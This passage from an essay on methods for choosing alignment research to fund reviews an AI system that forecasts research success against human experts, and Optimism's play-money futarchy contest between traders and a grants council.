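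Twenty-five human experts judged pairs from research on language processing and were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The study's own system, which combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding relevant papers, was right 64.4% of the time. Those percentages fit 22 and 29 correct answers out of 45. If the test was that small, the experts' true accuracy could easily be 60%, and the system's lead is less certain than it looks.

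On the full test set, the system reached 77% accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The system seems to have needed thousands of examples with known outcomes in addition to general knowledge of the literature. Researchers seldom get this kind of practice, since most see the results of only a few dozen projects in a career and hardly ever write down a prediction first.

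The experts' poor result is discouraging for anyone who relies on researchers' taste, because the questions were concrete, concerned methods in the experts' own field, and already had answers. But predicting which of two similar methods will score higher may be harder in one respect than judging agendas, because the difference can depend on implementation details that no description mentions. An expert might be bad at these predictions and still be right that a whole line of work is a dead end.

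Published papers are also an unusual sample because ideas that fail completely often never appear, so the system may have learned what successful papers sound like. The researchers partly checked this by testing the system on unpublished ideas, including some AI-generated ones. It was right about 64% of the time, which is clearly lower than 77% but better than guessing.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards, using much smaller models. It proposes having such a model shortlist ideas before anyone tests them. This could help an interpretability team choose which of several techniques to try first, but not help anyone choose between interpretability and agent foundations, because no leaderboard includes both. A funder who relied on it anyway would also favour agendas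 that have benchmarks, which is close to Wentworth's complaint.

### A decision market against a grants council

The contest Optimism ran before Geodesic's experiment is the best available comparison between a decision market and a committee. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that traders and the network's usual grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects. Each chosen project received 100,000 of the network's tokens. The grants were meant to increase the value of the assets deposited with each project on Optimism and related networks, measured over 84 days from March to June 2025.

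The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots and were left with 430 traders, who used play money. This table shows every project that either side put in its top five:

| Project | Growth forecast by the market | Market's rank | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | $59 million | 1 | 2 |
| SuperForm | $48 million | 2 | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | $47 million | 3 | 6 |
| Avantis | $44 million | 4 | not in top ten |
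| Polynomial | $41.2 million | 5 | not in top ten |
| Extra Finance | $39.7 million | 7 | 1 |
| Reservoir Protocol | $38.8 million | 8 | 5 |
| Gyroscope | $37.4 million | 10 | 4 |

The market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which had missed the council's top five by one point. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer among both sides' choices. The results of the council's choices were closer to the middle. A funder who expects a few alignment projects to produce most of the value might prefer the market's pattern, but one contest isn't enough to show that markets usually behave this way.

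The traders' forecasts were far too high. They expected the five winners to grow by about $239 million in total, but the actual growth was about $31 million, according to a comment from the council's side on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. The average overestimate was roughly $42 million per project, about twice the gap between the market's first and tenth places. Equal overestimates would have left the ranking unchanged, but these were uneven. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, didn't grow at all. It had focused on spreading a token that people could deposit elsewhere, while the official measure counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself. The council had ranked it second, so both sides seem to have misunderstood the question.

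Optimism suggests several reasons for the inflated forecasts. Traders risked only play money, the market's starting value may have influenced them, and anyone who wanted a particular project to win could push up its price. Geodesic's markets also used play money, and some of their traders had an interest in the outcome.

The council's side also objected in its comment that the comparison was unfair because council members had received little more than a list of names, whereas they normally evaluate specific grant plans in detail. Some members left part of their ballot blank. The organisers replied that they had advised the council to run its usual process and that any departure from it was the council's decision. Either way, the contest didn't show how well a committee can perform.

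The two methods agreed more than their top fives suggest. The top fives share two projects, which is weak evidence of agreement because two random lists of five from 22 projects would share at least two about 31% of the time. The published top tens share seven projects (Optimism reported six in its text), and chance would produce an overlap of seven or more less than 5% of the time. Traders and council members probably used some of the same information, such as which projects were already large.

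The comment proposes random selection as a better control, which an alignment fund could easily adopt. It could draw five extra projects by lot from the applications that had passed a basic check, and later see whether its panel or market had chosen better than chance. Optimism could have made that comparison after 84 days, but an alignment fund would need to wait several years and would still have to decide what to measure.
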